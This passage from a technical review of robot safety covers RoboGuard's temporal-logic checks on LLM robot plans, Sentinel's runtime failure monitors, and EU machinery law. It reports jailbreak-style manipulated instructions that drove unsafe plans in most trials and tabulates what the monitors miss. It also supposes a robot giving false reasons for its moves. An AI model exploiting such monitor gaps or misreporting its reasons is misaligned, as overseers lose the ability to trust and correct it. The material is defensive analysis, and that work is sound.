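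*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) reads concepts from the activations of Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that plays chess. An older program, Stockfish 8, scores positions for concepts such as king safety. A linear classifier uses these scores to find the direction in Leela's activations that corresponds to each concept, and a language model writes commentary based on the concepts most relevant to a move. The commentary therefore draws on Leela's internal signals, but the presence of a concept in those signals doesn't show that Leela chose the move because of it. The method also finds only concepts that someone has chosen to label, as does a decision tree fitted to an agent's log.

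Other methods do not use concepts. *RoboIRS* (2026) trains a classifier to separate activations from successful and failed runs, then steers the robot in the direction of success. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) also learns from success and failure, and it works on Diffusion Policy, which generates movements without a language model. These methods can push a policy towards success without anyone knowing what the direction represents, so they cannot confirm or refute the reason a narrator gives.

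Changing what the camera shows may be more informative for such policies. Grant and colleagues also tested ACT, a small policy with no language input. When they hid one region of the workspace from its camera, its success rate at passing a cube from one arm to the other fell from 100% to 10%. The policy evidently uses something in that region, and a tester could find out what by changing the objects there one at a time.

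## RoboGuard and Sentinel: checking the plan and watching the motion

Tests on a model's internal signals mostly take place in a laboratory, but a runtime check operates while the robot is working and can stop it. RoboGuard checks a language model's plan before the robot moves, and Sentinel monitors the control policy during the movement. Neither relies on the robot's explanations being true. But RoboGuard's guarantee covers only the plan, and Sentinel cannot check whether the task was acceptable. From January 2027, European law will require some machines to tell their operators what they are going to do and why, but it does not require the reasons to be true.

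### Turning general rules into formulas

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots directed by a language model. The person setting up the robot supplies general rules, such as "stay away from hazardous areas", and a list of the robot's commands. In the experiments, the commands included "goto", which drives the robot to a region, and "inspect", which has it examine an object.

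A program cannot check a plan against such a general rule, because what counts as hazardous depends on the building. So RoboGuard also receives a map, which the robot updates from its sensors. The map lists regions and objects, the routes between regions, and the region from which the robot can reach each object.

A protected language model then applies each rule to the map and writes constraints on the robot's commands. This model never receives the user's instructions, so those instructions cannot make it drop a rule. It writes the constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. G means "always", F means "eventually", ! means "not" and → means "implies". For example, G(!goto(construction_1)) means that at every step of the plan, the robot does not go to construction_1.

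| General rule | On the map | Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid hazardous areas | A construction zone | G(!goto(construction_1)) | Never go there |
| Do not harm anyone | A person in region ground_21 | G(!goto(ground_21)) | Never go to that region |
| Do not harm anyone | A doorway | G(goto(doorway_1) → F(!goto(doorway_1))) | After going to the doorway, leave it |
| Respect privacy | A person | G(!inspect(person_1)) | Never inspect that person |

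### Checking and replacing a plan

RoboGuard joins the constraints into one formula, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, where ∧ means "and". A program converts the formula into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. The program then feeds the plan into the automaton one command at a time. The plan passes if the automaton finishes in an accepting state.

Suppose the delivery robot plans to go to the corridor and then to doorway_1. This plan fails because it ends with the automaton still in a state that means "in the doorway and yet to leave". If the plan continues to an office, it passes. Any plan that includes construction_1 fails.

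Ravichandran and colleagues write that a failed plan is replaced by the one that follows it as closely as the constraints allow. If the robot had to visit the corridor, the construction zone and the office, the replacement would presumably keep the corridor and the office. The algorithm printed in the paper, however, returns the original plan if it passes and otherwise returns only φ_safe, which mostly specifies what the robot must not do. Getting a useful alternative from φ_safe would require a further step.

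The researchers prove that the result always satisfies φ_safe, whatever plan the language model proposes. The proof does not cover whether φ_safe is correct, so a dangerous plan can pass if the protected model leaves out a constraint.

### Unsafe plans and ordinary tasks

The researchers tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o, including on instructions manipulated to produce harmful plans. The table shows the simulation results from 210 trials of each kind of harmful request.

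| Outcome | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks carried out | 100% | 100% |
| Unsafe plans executed, plainly worded requests | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe plans executed, manipulated instructions | 92.3% | 2.3% |

In the hardest condition, the robot executed 5.2% of the unsafe plans. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all the unsafe plans and allowed all ten ordinary tasks.

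The remaining failures came from missing or wrong constraints, as the proof implies. When the protected model did not write out its reasoning before each constraint, the share of unsafe plans executed in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

The evidence that RoboGuard does not interfere with ordinary work is weaker. The tasks were simple, such as counting chairs or finding a place to sit, and there were only ten for each kind of environment. A guardrail that wrongly blocked one task in ten on average would still allow all ten about 35% of the time. Few of the tasks required the robot to approach anyone, and the constraint that keeps it out of any region containing a person would also stop a delivery robot from handing over a parcel.

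Designers can change RoboGuard's rules to suit the job. For a simulated disaster robot, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders. RoboGuard then allowed every ordinary task, including assessing injured people, and reduced the share of unsafe plans from 97.5% to 2.5%.

### From an approved plan to the floor

RoboGuard's constraints depend on the accuracy of its map. In one real-world run, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard set no limits on where the robot could go. It added a constraint once the robot's sensors had detected someone, but it can't do this for a person the sensors miss. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong map would cause safety failures.

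The constraints also cover only the commands in the plan, not the robot's speed or its distance from a person. They may not control its route either, because the "goto" command finds its own path. A robot with an approved plan to reach the loading bay could drive through construction_1 on the way, unless the navigation program also treats that region as closed. The doorway constraint has no time limit, so a plan that enters and then leaves the doorway would pass even if the robot stood there for an hour. The researchers note that temporal logic may be unsuitable when safety depends on the physics of the movement.

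In these experiments, a conventional navigation program drove the robot. A learned policy would follow the plan less reliably. The VLA π0.5 often carried out a familiar task even after researchers had changed the instruction, so it might pick up a knife when the approved plan was to pick up a cup, and the proof about the plan would still be valid.

### Detecting erratic movement

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, which is designed to detect such failures of movement. Sentinel monitors diffusion policies, which generate movements by removing random noise. These policies predict a sequence of actions, execute the first part and then predict again, so successive predictions overlap. If a policy predicts 16 steps and executes 8, its next prediction shares 8 steps with the previous one.

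When a policy is working well, the overlapping predictions should roughly agree. But comparing one sampled movement with the next would cause false alarms, because there may be two good ways to pass an obstacle and the samples may differ by chance. Sentinel instead samples many movements each time and compares their distributions. The measure, called STAC, adds up the differences over the run:

η = Σ D(π̄_i, π̃_{i+1})

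Here π̄_i is the earlier distribution over the shared steps, π̃_{i+1} is the later one, and D is a statistical distance such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the policy gives left and right a 50% chance each in both predictions, D is zero. If it goes from 90% left to 90% right, D is 1.76. With a threshold of 3, two such reversals would set off the alarm. Because η is a running total, a policy that is slightly unsteady throughout can also set it off.

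The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of a set of successful runs stayed below it. This limits false alarms in new runs of the same kind, but it does not guarantee that STAC will catch failures. The limit is also loose when there are few runs to set the threshold from. There were only ten on the real robot, and even a threshold at the highest of ten scores guarantees only that false alarms will occur in at most one successful run in 11.

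### Detecting steady failure

A policy can also fail smoothly, by standing still or by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. STAC is poor at catching these failures, so Sentinel has a second check. A vision-language model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is failing. When GPT-4o received only a single image instead of the video, it raised a false alarm in every successful run.

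GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. That is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but far too slow for an arm that is swinging about, so Sentinel uses STAC to detect erratic movement. Newer models may answer faster.

| Test | Measure | STAC | Video check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, simulated | Failures caught | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| Closing a box, simulated | False alarms in successful runs | 6% | 9% | 13% |
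| Pushing a chair, real | Failures caught | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Pushing a chair, real | False alarms in successful runs | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The failures in the box test were mostly erratic. In other simulated tests, where most failures were steady, STAC caught only 44% and the combination caught 93%. Agia and colleagues report that Sentinel detected over 97% of failures across all their tests.

The test on the real robot included only ten failed runs and ten successful ones. A monitor that missed one failure in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time. Sentinel's alarms on the real robot came 9.6 seconds into the run on average. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not predict them, so an arm might hit someone before the alarm.

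STAC raised fewer false alarms than monitors that measure how unfamiliar a scene is. With boxes of unusual sizes, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time. Three such monitors raised an alarm in every one of those successful runs, while STAC did so in 7% of them. An operator would soon learn to ignore an alarm that went off for every new box.

### Newer monitors

Sentinel's distinction between erratic and steady failures is still in use, and the book-length *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) has a chapter on it. Agia and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, but a VLA can receive many different instructions, and newer monitors are designed for VLAs.

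Some of these monitors, such as *Progress Probes* and the alarm by Ahmed and colleagues, use the policy's internal signals instead of its movements. Their alarm was much less reliable on a real robot than in simulation. The fresh model that judged the final images in *RUIBench* could catch a failure only after the movement had ended.

### What the two checks miss

A robot could use RoboGuard and Sentinel together, though nobody appears to have tested the combination. Based on how they work, they would probably catch the following problems:

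| Problem | RoboGuard | STAC | Video check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan includes a forbidden region | Yes | No | No |
| The policy keeps switching between two routes | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| The policy smoothly picks up the wrong object | No | No | Often |
| The arm passes close to someone's face and places the cup correctly | No | No | Rarely |
| The policy skilfully carries out a harmful plan that breaks no constraint | No | No | No |

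The video check can catch a wrong object only if its task description matches the current step of the plan. With the user's original request, "tidy the room", almost any smooth movement could look like progress. The check also doesn't assess whether the described task is safe. If the director orders the robot to bring a toddler a knife, the check would count prompt delivery as good progress. SEAL, which compares predicted outcomes with the plan before the robot moves, doesn't assess whether the plan is safe either. The ASIMOV benchmarks test whether a director recognises such dangers, but they do not check its orders while the robot is working.

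Engineers could apply RoboGuard's constraints to the robot's measured position as well as to its plan. A program could look up the robot's current region ten times a second and stop the robot if it was entering construction_1, whatever the plan was. The boundary would need a margin, because a robot moving at 1 metre a second travels 10 cm between checks and then needs room to brake. This check would catch a policy that drives the robot into a forbidden region, but not one that picks up the wrong object.

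### European machinery law from 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machinery sold in the EU, including industrial robots, but excludes cars. For machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, it requires that:

- the control system does not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space
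- it is possible to correct the machine at all times
- software-based safety systems record data on their safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year

The limit on task and movement space goes further than RoboGuard's check of the plan, because it applies to what the machine does. If a policy carried a robot into a forbidden area, that would break the limit even if the plan had been approved.

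The record-keeping rule covers the safety systems, but not the policy's ordinary choices or the language layer's messages. The data serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies with the regulation. The rule gives no right to see the data to a worker who wants to know why a robot turned towards them.

The regulation requires stricter assessment for safety functions that use "self-evolving" machine learning, but it is also unclear whether that term covers a policy that learned its behaviour in training and no longer changes. A learned monitor that can stop the robot might need the stricter assessment, while the policy it monitors might not, because moving a cup is not a safety function.

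The EU changed the rules for AI in machinery in 2026 but kept the start date. Previously, AI systems used as safety components in machines would also have had to meet the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, removes that direct obligation. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

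Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. The driver gets no warning that explains the failure, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. In the meantime, manufacturers can follow technical standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

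Their concern about the future rules is reasonable, since nobody knows yet what they will contain. But the Omnibus sets the same date, August 2028, for high-risk AI in other regulated products, so the delay isn't specific to machinery. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply in the meantime.

### Standards for robots that balance

When either of Sentinel's checks raises an alarm, the robot stops. Stopping is usually safe for an arm bolted to a table, but a two-legged robot that cuts the power to its motors will fall over, perhaps onto someone. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, warns in a report on humanoids that most robot standards assume the machine is fixed in place or stable when standing still.

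The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. According to the ISO proposal, the standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites. Novanta, a company taking part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. By June 2026, ISO had a committee draft under review.

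A European version is also being prepared. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026) links it to the Machinery Regulation, but the EU has not yet cited it in its Official Journal. Until it does, following the standard will not create a legal presumption that a humanoid complies with the regulation.

Humanoids are arriving faster than the standard for them. Rachman and colleagues put shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. China may be ahead on regulation. *Standards and Regulations*, from the trade site Robot Today, describes it as the only jurisdiction with a complete national standard for humanoids.

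ISO 25785-1 covers only industrial sites. For homes, ISO is revising its 12-year-old standard for personal care robots. The draft covers identifying hazards and assessing risks, but IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the draft includes no limits or test methods. A manufacturer could therefore identify the risk of a robot handing a child something dangerous without having to keep such failures below any particular rate.

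### Must a robot's explanation be true?

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt autonomous machines to communicate their planned actions to operators "in a comprehensible manner", including what the machine is going to do and why. The rule is one of the regulation's ergonomic principles, which aim to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress.

It does not require the stated reason to be the real one. If the delivery robot announced "I am turning left to avoid a person" whenever it was about to turn at a dark tile, the message would be comprehensible, so the robot could arguably satisfy the wording while giving a false reason every time.

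Other parts of the regulation may cover some false statements indirectly. Manufacturers must assess the hazards their machines create, and a wrong announcement can be a hazard. If the robot announces a left turn and goes right, it may hit someone who relied on the announcement. A false reason for a correctly announced turn is harder to treat as a hazard, because it may cause no harm until the owner moves the robot to a building with different floors.

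None of these laws and standards appears to require explanations to be true. An inspector could compare a robot's announcements with its movements by watching it. To check the reasons it gives, the inspector would have to change the scene, for example by covering the tile, and the Machinery Regulation's rule on explanations does not mention such a test.
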